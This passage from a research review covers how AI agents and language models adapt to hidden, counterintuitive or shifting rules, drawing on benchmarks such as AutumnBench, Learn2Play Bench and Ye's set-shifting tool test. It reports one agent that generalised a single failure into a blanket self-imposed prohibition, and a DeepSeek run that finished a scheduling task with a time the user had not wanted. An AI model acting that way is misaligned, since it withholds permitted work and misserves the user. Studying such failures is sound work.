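In DeepMind's experiments, this ability depended heavily on training. A simple recurrent network, which compresses its history into one running summary, could not adapt in these tasks. A transformer, which can look back at many separate moments, did best. Agents also did better with 25 billion training tasks than with 200 million, especially on the tasks they found hardest. Agents trained on up to six attempts stopped improving after 13 attempts, but those trained on up to 24 kept improving for longer.

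To compare AdA with people, the researchers designed 30 new tasks and recruited 100 players, who first completed 23 practice tasks. Both AdA and the players improved with more attempts, and AdA's scores rose at least as steeply on most tasks. This supports the claim that AdA and the players learned at a similar speed. It is weaker evidence about who played better, because the players reported lag and the researchers measured all scores against those of a version of AdA that had trained on the test tasks.

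AdA also had far more preparation. It trained for 100 billion steps, or more than 400 years of play at 7.5 observations a second. The people had a lifetime of other experience but only a short course in this world.

The clearest difference appeared in a task where the player must bring two objects together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it. The player has to push them with a third object instead. People could do this, but AdA couldn't, even after a demonstration by an expert human player. Using one object to move another was extremely rare in AdA's training tasks.

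AdA's results do not show how it would handle a mid-trial change. The hidden rules stayed the same through all attempts at a task, and its memory was cleared before the next task. Its training never rewarded it for rechecking a rule it had already discovered.

### Later agents and language models

*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, still describes AdA as the state of the art in its field. More recent work has extended the idea. *METTA* (2026) tests memory-based adaptation in settings that include a maze where the agent may explore for a long time before it gets any reward, so it must remember what it saw much earlier. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) applies the same kind of training to a language model, which practises games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack over repeated attempts and is then tested on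 different ones, such as Mastermind.

In *Adapting Like Humans* (2025), a vision-language agent reflects on its play and continues reinforcement learning during the test. It scored highest on 9 of 12 Atari games left out of its fine-tuning. These games may not have been entirely new to it, because Atari games are famous and the underlying model's training data could have included text about them.

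Some language models now come close to human performance on games they were not trained on. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested eight reasoning models and 32 people on 12 games of the kind EMPA played. The models received text descriptions of coloured objects and kept a record of their observations and reasoning. People solved 75% of the levels they faced, the best reasoning model 65%, the weakest 11%, EMPA 64% and Double DQN 28%. All but one of the reasoning models were closer to people than EMPA was in the number of actions they needed for a first win.

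The solve rates are only roughly comparable. People had 60 seconds per level, while the models had a limited number of steps and had to win twice before moving on. The models' instructions also included general hints about such games and about discovering rules. But the study tested only Qwen and DeepSeek models, which were not the strongest available.

The models were slower than people to benefit from a win. People's later wins on the same level took a median of 32 steps, compared with 45 to 88 for the models. Some models repeated their first winning route exactly, even after describing a shorter one in their reasoning. Botos and colleagues found that this tendency was weaker in larger Qwen models and almost absent in the DeepSeek models.

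Like people, these models seem to rely on priors. In *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026), a vision-language model picks out useful moments for a reinforcement-learning agent to study. The paper reports an experiment based on the one by Dubey and colleagues. When the researchers made keys look like lava, or replaced every object with an abstract pattern, the agent learned more slowly and succeeded less often. They changed only the pictures shown to the vision-language model, so the agent must have done worse because the model's guidance was poorer.

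### Broad preparation or efficient learning?

The argument for broad training is that it can supply any priors an agent lacks, so that even a new task consists of familiar parts. An agent trained widely enough might then rarely meet anything truly new. AdA's improvement with a larger pool of tasks supports this view, as do the language models' results in unfamiliar games.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that this would not make the agent intelligent, because developers can produce skill with built-in knowledge or training data. Its example is a program that stores a huge number of game situations, each with a good action, and looks up the closest match. With unlimited data, the program could play any video game, although it would have almost no ability to generalise.

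Chollet instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. In simplified form, his measure is an average over a chosen range of tasks:

$$\text{intelligence}\sim\text{average of}\left[\frac{\text{skill}\times\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}\right]$$

Generalisation difficulty is high when the simplest solution to the practice situations fails in the test. Experience is the relevant new information that practice offers, and information that a slow learner fails to absorb counts again when it reappears. Priors measure how much of the solution the system has at the start. If $H(S)$ is the length of the shortest program that solves the task, and $H(S\mid A)$ is the length of the shortest one that can also draw on the untrained system $A$, then

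$$\text{priors}=\frac{H(S)-H(S\mid A)}{H(S)}$$

Suppose the shortest program that solves a task takes 1,000 bits, but only 200 if it can use the system. The system supplies 800 of the 1,000 bits, so its priors are 0.8. In practice nobody can calculate this, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Chollet therefore recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, on tasks that require no more than people's innate knowledge of objects, goals, numbers and space. ARC-AGI-3 later applied his definition of intelligence to unfamiliar games.

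By this standard, AdA's quick adaptation is less impressive because 25 billion tasks prepared it for the test. The same applies to people, who finished the original platform game in 1.8 minutes partly because they already knew what keys and ladders were for. Part of their lead over agents in ordinary games therefore also comes from preparation.

Chollet's approach also has a weakness. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a benchmark built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles instead of general intelligence. Chollet does not claim that his definition of intelligence is the only valid one. How an agent was prepared may not matter to someone deploying it, as long as its training covers the situations it will meet.

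The two views lead to different predictions about tasks unlike any in training. If broad training mainly makes more situations familiar, an agent should need many more attempts as tasks become less like its training tasks. The number should rise much more slowly if training has also taught the agent to learn efficiently. AdA's failure to use one object to push another fits the first prediction, but one kind of task is not enough to decide between the two views.

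Chollet proposed a suitable test in 2019. Developers train an agent on one game, and an independent evaluator then creates variants the developers have never seen. The variants must differ enough that the simplest optimal program for the original game would not be optimal on them. The score is the amount of practice the agent needs on each variant to reach a set level of skill. Unlike the HackAtari tests, this test lets the agent learn each variant.

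A more direct experiment would remove one idea, such as using tools, from an agent's training. Researchers could then add unrelated tasks to the training set and measure how many attempts the agent needs to discover tool use. If the number falls, the agent has learned something general about how to learn. If it falls only when they add tasks that involve tools, familiarity with tools is the better explanation.

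Such an experiment is feasible for an agent like AdA, whose designers control every training task, but much harder for a language model trained on a large part of the internet. Disguising a test may not stop a model from recognizing it. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), researchers replaced the meaningful names in a set of small grid worlds with uninformative labels. The system's performance fell, but in 48 of 50 runs its output still mentioned MiniGrid, a well-known collection of such worlds. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (2025) recommends testing with newly designed games, which a model is less likely to have seen in training.

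## Can language models notice a changed rule in a world they have explored?

The language models of 2025 and early 2026 were poor at noticing a changed rule. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning*, let 517 people and several models explore small grid worlds, then asked them to identify when a rule changed. No model averaged more than about 22% on this task, while people scored 90% across all the tasks in the study. The true gap is probably smaller, because the human score reflects the better attempts at each problem, while each model had only one attempt.

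### Exploring without a goal

The study introduced a general protocol, WorldTest, and a benchmark built on it, AutumnBench. The player first explores a world without rewards or goals. The player can reset the world to its starting state any number of times and decides when to stop. After exploring, the player takes a test based on the same world.

Warrier and colleagues compare knowing an environment to knowing your own kitchen. Someone who cooks there regularly can guess how much longer a covered pot needs, plan the steps of a recipe, and notice in a rented flat that the knives are in a different drawer. A test that scores only one goal, such as winning a game, doesn't show whether a player can use its knowledge in all these ways.

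AutumnBench has 43 worlds, most of them 16 cells by 16. Some resemble Atari games, and others simulate growing plants or sandcastles. Just under half involve chance. Each world comes with three problems, which makes 129 in total:

- In masked-frame prediction, the player watches a recording in which part of the grid is hidden and picks the missing part from six options.
- In planning, the player has to make part of the grid match a target layout.
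- In change detection, the player acts in a version of the world where one rule changes partway through, and has to say when.

While they explore, players know what kind of test is coming but not its details. Warrier has put playable versions online, but the team keeps some problems private to prevent leaks.

The first version of the study tested Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. The revised version, *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, added Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, and the International Conference on Machine Learning accepted it in 2026. Warrier and colleagues also tested one 2026 model, Claude Opus 4.6, to check whether newer models had caught up.

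### Finding the moment of change

In an example world from the study's appendix, the player moves a grey probe around a 5×5 grid with the arrow keys, looking for hidden treasure. Clicking on a treasure reveals it. A blue bar at the top shows how far the probe is from the nearest treasure, but it may be one cell too long or too short.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the up key starts to move the probe down after the player uncovers a treasure. To catch this change, the player has to uncover a treasure and then press up. The original sensor could have produced a bar that is one cell too long, so such a bar would not be evidence of a change.

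The formal definition works the same way. Let $o_{0:t}$ be everything the player has seen up to step $t$, and $a_{1:t}$ the actions it has taken. The change occurs at the first step where these observations become impossible under the old rules:

$$t^*=\min\{\,t\ge 1 : P_{\text{old}}(o_{0:t}\mid a_{1:t})=0\,\}$$

The instructions warn the player that one rule will change and that it will lose points for reporting a change too early. An agent at work seldom gets such a warning. When the player thinks it has seen the change, it reports this, then looks back through the frames and selects the one where the change first appeared. A player that notices late can therefore still get full marks, which would not be possible under NovPhy's measure of detection delay. The player also doesn't have to recover from the change.

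If the player selects step $t$, and $r=t/t^*$, its score is

$$\text{score}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } t<t^*-1\\ 1 & \text{if } t=t^*-1 \text{ or } t=t^*\\ \dfrac{1.377}{1-re^{-r}}-1.178 & \text{if } t>t^*\end{cases}$$

Choosing a step slightly too early scores much lower than choosing one far too late. If the rule changes at step 20, choosing step 19 or 20 scores 1, while choosing step 18 scores 0. Choosing step 30 scores 0.89, step 40 scores 0.71 and step 100 scores 0.25. A late choice never scores below 0.199.

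Any answer after the change would have earned at least 19.9%, so Claude 4 Sonnet, which averaged 9.5%, must have scored zero on more than half of the 43 problems. On those problems, it may have chosen a frame too early, failed to trigger the change or never submitted an answer.

Three of the six models scored lower than a player with no understanding of the world could. Warrier and colleagues found that random actions triggered the change within 1,000 steps 80% of the time, averaged over the worlds. A player that acted at random for 1,000 steps and then chose the last frame would therefore average at least 0.80 × 0.199, or about 16%.

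### How the models scored

| Model | Change detection | Masked-frame prediction | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.8% | 44.2% | 55.8% |
| o3 | 22.2% | 27.9% | 32.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 9.5% | 30.2% | 34.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.3% | 25.6% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.6% | 25.6% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.7% | 19.5% | 20.9% |

People scored higher than the models on all three tasks, averaging 90.2%. Even with perfect scores on prediction and planning, they would have needed about 71% on change detection to reach that average, which is more than three times the best model's score.

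Guessing would get 17% of the prediction problems right, not far below the weaker models' scores. In planning, random actions reached the target within 1,000 steps 40% of the time, more often than any of the five 2025 models. Those models probably stopped after far fewer steps, which would partly explain their low scores. Persistence may also have helped people, whose version of each world advanced by three to eight steps a second, so they could get through 1,000 steps in two to six minutes.

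Opus 4.6 scored 39.9% overall, compared with 27.5% for the previous best model, but it did no better than o3 or Gemini 2.5 Flash at change detection. Each model attempted each of the 43 problems once, so a pass rate near 50% has a standard error of almost 8 percentage points. The small differences between the top three change detection scores could therefore be due to chance, but the improvement in planning is fairly convincing.

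Change detection also seems to depend on different abilities from those that other benchmarks measure. Across the models, overall AutumnBench scores had a rank correlation of 0.89 with scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The correlation was only 0.26 for change detection alone. Warrier and colleagues suggest that existing benchmarks don't directly test whether a model can tell how an environment's rules have changed, but six models are too few to establish this.

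Opus 4.6 appears to be the only 2026 model with published AutumnBench scores. Much stronger models have come out since, and how well they detect changes on this test is unknown.

Warrier and colleagues also report that more computation did not help in 18 of the 43 worlds. They compared cheaper models with more expensive ones, rather than giving the same model more time to think. Each model attempted each of a world's three problems only once, so luck could easily have changed which worlds seemed to benefit. The 18 worlds also tended to be very easy or very hard, so a somewhat better model would make little difference in them.

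### Resets as experiments

One of the two causes Warrier and colleagues give for the gap is that people explored better. People reset the worlds more often than the models did, apparently to run experiments. In the treasure world, for instance, a player could reset, repeat the same moves and click on a different cell. Any difference in the result would probably come from the click.

To see whether players used resets this way, the researchers compared equal numbers of actions just before and just after each reset. They found the longest series of actions that appeared in the same order in both sets, allowing for gaps, and divided its length by the number of actions in one set. Suppose a player's last five actions before a reset are right, right, up, click and wait, and the first five afterwards are right, right, down, click and wait. Four of the five match in order, so the ratio is 0.8. People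 averaged 0.64, while the models ranged from 0.19 for o3 to 0.36 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Part of this difference may come from the interface. The human version of each world kept running, and the software entered a wait whenever a person did nothing during a step. The researchers treated waits as deliberate actions. If their records include the automatic waits, two windows that each contain 60% waits would have a ratio of at least 0.6, even if the person had repeated nothing on purpose. The models' worlds paused until the model chose an action, so their records would contain no automatic waits.

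Click counts also suggest that people explored more selectively. In one world they clicked on an average of 76 different cells, while no model averaged more than 23. In another, people clicked on one cell and o3 on 11. (Warrier and colleagues write that people clicked on more cells than every model in every world, but their table contradicts this.) People evidently clicked a lot where it was useful and soon stopped where it wasn't. The models tended to keep pressing all four arrow keys whether or not it was useful.

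A more direct measure of exploration is the share of a world's rules that took effect at least once while the player explored. It was 92.5% for people, 82.5% for Claude 4 Sonnet and between 69% and 78% for the other four 2025 models. Models generally scored higher in worlds where they had seen more of the rules take effect. But Claude 4 Sonnet saw most of the rules take effect and still passed only about a third of the prediction and planning problems, so limited exploration can't fully explain the low scores, although seeing a rule take effect once may not be enough to work it out.

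Warrier and colleagues acknowledge that the study does not show that resetting caused people's better results. Players who understand a world well may just be better at thinking of experiments to run. Researchers could test whether resetting helps by taking the reset button away from half of the human participants.

### Holding on to a mistaken rule

The other proposed cause is that models failed to revise their beliefs. According to Warrier and colleagues, models often recognised during a test that what they saw contradicted a rule they had inferred earlier, but still based their answer on the old rule. Singh and colleagues found a similar gap between noticing and revising in agents working on altered computers.

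This evidence comes mainly from masked-frame prediction, where the rules stay the same throughout, so a contradiction means that the player misunderstood the world while exploring. The evidence shows that models had trouble correcting their own mistakes, which may also hurt them when a rule changes. But it doesn't directly explain their low scores on change detection.

The appendix includes Claude 4 Sonnet's notes from one of these problems, in a world with a single blue cell. Claude pressed the right arrow, saw the cell move left and concluded that the controls were reversed. It then noted that the up and down arrows also moved the cell left. The researchers list this world among those that involve chance, so the cell was probably moving at random. Claude's notes don't mention waiting for a step, which would probably have shown that the cell moved by itself.

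In the test recording, the cell moved even though nobody had pressed a key. Claude noticed that this differed from what it had seen before and suggested gravity as the cause. A few frames later it described the movement as a regular oscillation, and then as a steady rise. Claude revised its rule several times, but it never questioned its assumption that the movement followed a fixed pattern.

A player can also know the rules but use them badly. Warrier and colleagues built a program with access to each world's true rules, and it still scored below people on all three tasks. To detect a change, it ran the old and new versions of a world with the same random actions and reported the first difference between them. But in a world that involves chance, two runs can differ even when no rule has changed. The researchers repeated the procedure 10,000 times to limit this problem, but that may not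 have eliminated it. When planning, the program searched only ten moves ahead.

A better method, which the appendix also describes, is to measure how surprising each new frame is. If $\hat p$ is the probability that the player's world model gives to frame $x_t$, the player reports a change when

$$-\log \hat p(x_t)>\kappa H$$

Here $H$ is the model's average expected surprise, and $\kappa$ sets how cautious the player is about reporting a change. Suppose the bar in the treasure world has three equally likely readings and nothing else is uncertain. Each reading then has a surprise of $\log 3$, or about 1.1, so $H$ is also about 1.1. With $\kappa=2$, the threshold is 2.2, and no ordinary reading exceeds it. If the probe moves down when the player presses up, and the model gave that frame a probability of 0.001, the surprise is 6.9 and the player reports a change.

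The program with the true rules did not use this method, so its scores are a poor guide to how well a player with perfect knowledge could do. Warrier and colleagues nevertheless treat them as an upper limit for prediction-based methods on two of the tasks.

### Whose score is the human score?

Warrier and colleagues collected 20 human attempts at each problem, about five from each participant, and took the 80th percentile as the human score. They explain that online participants vary in how hard they try, and that they wanted the score to represent an average person who takes the task seriously. That aim is reasonable, but this scoring method greatly raises the human result.

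Prediction and planning problems are pass or fail, so the 80th percentile is a pass whenever at least five of the 20 attempts succeed. If exactly a quarter of people had solved each of these problems, the human score would have been 100%, even though a typical person would have solved only 25% of them. Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 each solved slightly more than 25% with one attempt per problem.

Scoring the models the same way could raise their scores considerably. If a model had a 30% chance of solving each problem, at least five of 20 attempts would succeed on about 76% of the problems, but if it always solved the same 30% and no others, its score would stay at 30%. One attempt at each problem isn't enough to tell these cases apart. Averaging all the human attempts and giving each model several attempts would make the comparison much fairer.

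People saw each world as a coloured grid and could follow movement at a glance. Models received the grid as rows of colour words, up to 625 words for the largest world, and had to work out what had moved. But the models had no time limit, while people had to keep up with the moving world. The models also received the full record of their observations and actions, but not their private reasoning from earlier turns, so they had to write a theory in a scratchpad to carry it forward.

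People had an interactive tutorial, while the models had only written instructions. To test whether the wording mattered, Warrier and colleagues tried four prompts on the 24 problems from eight of the worlds. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 26% with the original prompt and 6% with one that Claude had helped revise. The other two models' scores varied by less than 7 percentage points, and o3 did best when its prompt included worked examples from the human tutorial. Warrier and colleagues conclude that ability matters more than wording. No prompt brought any model above 27%, which supports this conclusion. But Claude 4 Sonnet's results suggest that its score in the main experiment could have been quite different with other instructions.

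## What do language-model agents do when rules are counterintuitive or shift without notice?

By late 2026, nearly all the language-model agents in one large study learned games with counterintuitive rules better than the average student, though none matched the best student at each game. Agents did less well when a rule changed partway through a session. Some kept calling tools that had stopped working, and in another test no model fully regained its earlier accuracy. Most studies of these mid-session changes didn't test people, so they don't show how agents compare with people.

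### Games that defy expectation

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 text games with hidden rules that a model is unlikely to have read about. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, while working hard does not. In another, Poisoner, the player serves dishes to a king and has to work out his tastes from what he rejects. As in AutumnBench, players discover the rules by acting, but these games have a goal and a score. The rules never change, so the only expectations a player has to give up are the ones it brought to the game.

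Players attempt most games five times and the five hardest ten times. Scores are percentages of a reference score, which is the best possible score for most games. The agents are frozen, but most keep some record of their earlier attempts. Li and colleagues ran 11 models in OpenCode, a harness (software that passes a model its observations, stores its memory and carries out its actions). They also tested two models in their makers' own harnesses and recruited 21 to 30 college students for each game.

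| Player | Best score | Average score | Gain from early to late attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max in OpenCode | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 |
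| Claude Sonnet 5 in OpenCode | 55.9 | 35.6 | 15.7 |
| Average student | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 |

The top students reached higher peaks than any agent, as Li and colleagues emphasise, but the way the students were chosen accounts for much of the lead. The paper takes the best of more than 20 students separately for each game, so the top students' score of 84.3 need not be any one person's. An agent's best score is the average of its peaks in three runs. Peaks of 40, 60 and 80 would therefore give an agent 60, whereas three students with those peaks would give a top score of 80. The best of 25 draws from a normal distribution lies about two standard deviations above the mean, so a standard deviation of about 20 points among students would be enough to produce a top score of 84 from an average of 43.6.

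The average student scored higher than only one of the 11 models in OpenCode. That comparison has problems too. Some students seem to have stopped investigating. In Model Auditor, where players probe a machine to learn how it works, the two best students made 40 and 17 probes on their first attempts but one and none on their fourth. The agents could also write programs to work out the machine's formula, but the students were not allowed to use code. Warrier and colleagues faced the same problem of uneven effort when they chose the 80th percentile as their human score.

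Students seem to have varied their play more between attempts than agents did. Li and colleagues compared the top three students in each game with six versions of an Opus 5 agent. Successive attempts had an average similarity of 0.54 for students and 0.66 for agents. After a drop in score, students set a new personal best on the next attempt 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. The evidence for this difference in recovery is weak because it rests on only 39 drops among students whom the researchers had chosen for their high peak scores. One of the six agents also had no memory of earlier attempts, so it could not tell that it was repeating itself.

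### New characters, same rules

In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout change between attempts while the underlying rules stay the same. In Poisoner, for instance, the menu changes but the king keeps the same tastes. To measure the effect of these changes, Li and colleagues also gave agents ten attempts at a version in which nothing changed, and compared the average improvement per attempt.

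Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per attempt when nothing changed and by 2.2 when the details did. GPT-5.6 Sol's gain fell from 3.7 to 1.8 points, and Opus 5's only from 4.1 to 3.5. Qwen 3.8 Max improved slightly faster when the details changed. The changes did not slow GPT-5.6 Sol when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, but it also improved more slowly there when nothing changed. The students did not play the unchanging versions, so it is unknown how much reshuffling slows people down.

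The agents that lost the most sometimes remembered what had worked without knowing why. In one Poisoner run, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at all three banquets in several attempts, even though the king had accepted some dishes from that position and rejected others. Opus 5 compared the accepted dishes with the rejected ones, inferred a condition involving five features, and repeatedly got full marks with new menus. GPT-5 Mini's mistake resembles shortcut learning, but the agent picked up the misleading cue within a few attempts rather than during training.

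### Raw histories and summaries

An agent can carry its experience forward as a complete transcript or as a summary of lessons. Li and colleagues compared the two while keeping the model the same. With Kimi K3, an agent that kept complete transcripts improved by 16.9 points from early to late attempts. Agents using four methods that condensed the experience into lessons, workflows or a revised prompt improved by 1.8 to 14.8 points, and an agent with no memory improved by 0.3.

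An agent that relies on summaries can turn one failure into a general prohibition. In GemForge, players fuse gems to make more valuable ones. One agent fused jade with opal and got worthless slag. Its revised prompt then contained a rule against fusing any gems at that level or the next, including combinations it had not tried. It finished with 83 of a possible 791 points. With a full transcript, the agent could have seen that it had tested only one pair.

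But transcripts weren't better for every model. With Opus 5, they gave a gain of 11.4 points, about the same as two of the four summary methods, and two of the four reached a higher best score. An Opus 5 agent in OpenCode, which could look back at its earlier attempts, also decided after a failed fusion never to combine gems of a certain level. Keeping the evidence makes it possible to correct such a rule, but the agent still has to doubt the rule first. (Retained memory also affects results on ARC-AGI-3.)

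### Tools that silently stop working

In Learn2Play Bench, an agent's correct conclusions stay correct. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) tests what happens when they become wrong. The agent handles 90 requests to schedule meetings, using three groups of look-up tools, A, B and C. The groups do the same job under different names, but only one works at a time. A call to either of the others returns only a failure notice.

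Group A works for the first 15 requests and group B for the next 25. Ye then saves the session and continues it in three ways: B keeps working (the control), A works again, or C works for the first time. All three continuations start from the same history, so a consistent difference from the control must come from the change. After another 25 requests, each continuation splits the same way.

Let $s_k$ be the share of look-up calls that go to the working group in the stretch after change $k$. Ye defines set-shifting accuracy as the product of these shares over all $K$ stretches:

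$$\Phi=\prod_{k=1}^{K}s_k$$

An agent can score low on this measure and still complete every task. For example, if it calls one working tool and one broken tool on every request, its share is 0.5 in each stretch and its accuracy after two changes is 0.25. Ye therefore also reports the completion rate, the fraction of requests where the agent uses a working look-up tool and the necessary supporting tools and takes no forbidden action, such as sending an email without permission. The table gives completion rates for the 25 requests after the session splits, averaged over 16 runs per model.

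| Model | B keeps working (control) | A works again | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

All four models did worst when the working group was one that had never worked before. DeepSeek often chose a group early and stayed with it. In one run, it was still calling group A when C became the working group, although A had stopped working 25 requests earlier. It noted that all its calls had failed, took a time from a supporting tool, drafted an email proposing 1:30 p.m. and finished, although the user had wanted a morning meeting. In another run, MiMo responded to the change by making eight calls instead of three, all to the two groups it already used.

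GPT-5.5 completed more tasks because it usually called several groups at once. After the change, only 25% of its calls went to group C, but it skipped C on just 13% of requests. A failed call carries no penalty in this test, so calling several groups is a sensible precaution, though it would be less attractive with slow or expensive tools. Claude Opus 4.8 behaved similarly in a smaller set of six runs and completed 99% of tasks after the change to C.

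Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had just worked and to switch groups as soon as it failed. GPT-5.5's set-shifting accuracy rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74, while the other two models hardly improved. So GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek could follow a good policy but did not adopt it on their own. Telling these two models that a failed tool was "temporarily unavailable" did not raise their accuracy, although Ye tried this in only a few runs. No people took the test.

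### Sorting cards and reversing rules

Ye's test draws on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists use to measure how flexibly a person changes approach. The player matches a card to one of four others by colour, shape or number, and learns only whether the match was right. After a run of correct matches, the rule changes without warning. Mistakes made by continuing to use the old rule are called perseverative errors.

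*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) compared 11 people with ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on versions of this test. A player completes a rule by making five correct matches in a row. A rule completed in $g$ cards scores $5/g$, and an unfinished rule scores 0. People averaged 0.782 from memory and 0.838 when they could see their earlier moves, as the models could. The best models matched or exceeded the human range when the cards were described in text. Weaker models had more trouble with pictures of the cards, and often stopped following a correct rule or returned to one that feedback had already shown to be wrong.

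A simplified case shows that there is little room above the human score. Suppose each of three rules would pick a different card and the player doesn't expect the rule to change. The first match after a change will be wrong. The player then has an even chance of choosing correctly between the two remaining rules, so making five correct matches takes six or seven cards. The average score is $(5/6+5/7)/2$, or about 0.77. A player can beat that by counting five correct matches and expecting the change, which is easier with a record of earlier moves. Some high scores may therefore reflect knowledge of the test's schedule as well as flexibility.

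Earlier results varied with the models and the version of the test. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), every model was substantially less accurate than people, and models did not make fewer perseverative errors as they saw more of the new rule. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), all the models except DeepSeek outperformed people. Most of the models' mistakes were perseverative, while people made more errors of other kinds. The models weren't necessarily rigid, because the paper counts as perseverative any mistake that comes from applying the old rule after a change. A player that made only the one unavoidable mistake after each change would therefore make only perseverative errors.

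Psychologists also use reversal learning, in which the correct and incorrect choices swap. People find the simplest version very easy. In *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025), people choosing between two options typically made one mistake after a reversal and then switched immediately, while macaques took several trials to adjust.

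Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, gave people and models a harder version of the task. The player sees one of four invented words, such as "baf", and answers left or right. From time to time, all four correct answers reverse together. A player who understands that the answers reverse together can change all of them after a single mistake, including those for words it hasn't seen since the reversal, while one who treats each word separately has to relearn all four.

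Zeng and Wang classed a session as showing inference if the player did better than chance on the trial right after its first mistake. In these sessions, people's accuracy on that trial was over 90% and the models' was about 80%. The jump in accuracy is partly due to selection, since only sessions with a jump qualified. The share of sessions that showed inference is more informative, and it was significantly smaller for the models than for people. The study covered 41 human sessions, 27 with commercial models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 328 with open models from the older Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Larger open models showed inference more often.

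Direct comparisons of models and people give mixed results. The best recent models match people at sorting cards described in text, but in the other task, models inferred a complete reversal from one mistake less often than people did. Both tasks are much simpler than the work of an agent with dozens of tools, where a failed tool call might have many possible causes.

### Rules that can lose their authority

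If agents hold on to outdated rules, one remedy is to make them keep track of the evidence for each rule. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, built a system that stores its world model as testable claims. Each claim has the form

$$C\land A\Rightarrow Y$$

where $C$ is a condition, $A$ an action and $Y$ the result that should follow. For example, if the agent is holding the blue key ($C$) and uses the door ($A$), the door opens ($Y$).

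A claim begins as a guess, often after an outcome that the system did not predict. A guess can prompt an experiment but cannot guide the agent's plans. To become a validated rule, it needs support from at least two separate episodes involving different objects or situations, so the event that suggested it is not enough. A counterexample first narrows the rule to the cases that the remaining evidence supports. If too little evidence remains, the rule can no longer guide plans, and it is retired if repeated counterexamples leave it with no support.

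Wang and colleagues tested this on small grid worlds in which the agent has 24 steps to open a locked door and lift a box in the next room. A red key matches the door but never works. The blue key works for the first 20 episodes and the green key for the next 20, and the agent isn't told about the switch. Besides this simple version, there are two with an added complication. In the conjunctive version, the agent can lift the box only if the door is shut and its hands are empty. In the multi-stage version, the key only unlocks the door, and the agent has to use the door again with empty hands to open it.

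In one series of conjunctive episodes, the rule about the blue key developed as follows:

1. In episode 5, an experiment confirms that the door opens when the agent uses it while holding the blue key. The rule fails almost immediately because it ignores whether the door is already open, and the system retires it.
2. In episode 6, the system validates a more careful rule that requires the door to be locked. This rule guides every plan until episode 20.
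3. The green key replaces the blue one, and the rule fails at the first decision of episodes 21 and 22. After these two failures, the system discards the evidence from before the change.
4. The agent starts succeeding again in episode 24, relying on experiments and the language model's own suggestions.
5. In episode 26, an experiment validates a new rule for the green key, which guides the remaining plans.

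The system thus replaced its rule within six episodes, or at most 144 steps. The reinforcement-learning agent in the original NovGrid test needed about 300,000 steps to adapt to a similar change of key, but it had to learn from rewards alone. EvoBelief receives structured records of what each action changed. Ordinary code, rather than the language model, turns these records into rules and schedules the experiments.

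The next table compares success rates with those of a matched system that uses the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but in which learned rules don't affect predictions or plans.

| Version | Without learned rules, before → after | EvoBelief, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive | 0% → 0% | 62% → 95% |
| Multi-stage | 2% → 0% | 78% → 82% |
| Simple | 48% → 50% | 83% → 78% |

EvoBelief succeeded more often after the change in the two harder versions, mainly because it had spent some of the earlier episodes learning the world's other rules, which still held when the key changed. On layouts of these versions that the researchers had not used in development, it solved 63% of episodes before the change and 76% after, compared with 2.5% and 0% for the matched system. That system keeps no rules between episodes, so it could not remember which key worked. WorldEvolver, a rival method that does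 keep a memory, is a fairer comparison. After the change, it solved 27% of the simple episodes and at most 17% of the harder ones.

Without the experiments, success on the two harder versions fell from 79% to under 1%, because the important rules never gathered enough support. Requiring independent confirmation made hardly any difference (70% success with it, 68% without). Wang and colleagues point out that these worlds are deterministic, so a single observation is usually reliable. Confirmation might matter more where results are noisy. No people played these worlds.

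### Exploring badly and settling early

Agents without such a system have to decide when to test a rule again. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) measured how well eight models did this in 256 simulated decision tasks. In an invented example, the agent handles computer-security alerts by choosing one of four responses, ranging from mild to strict. Under a hidden rule, failed logins call for a stricter response and older devices call for a milder one. Partway through, the amount of data transferred replaces failed logins in the rule, and older devices start to call for stricter responses.

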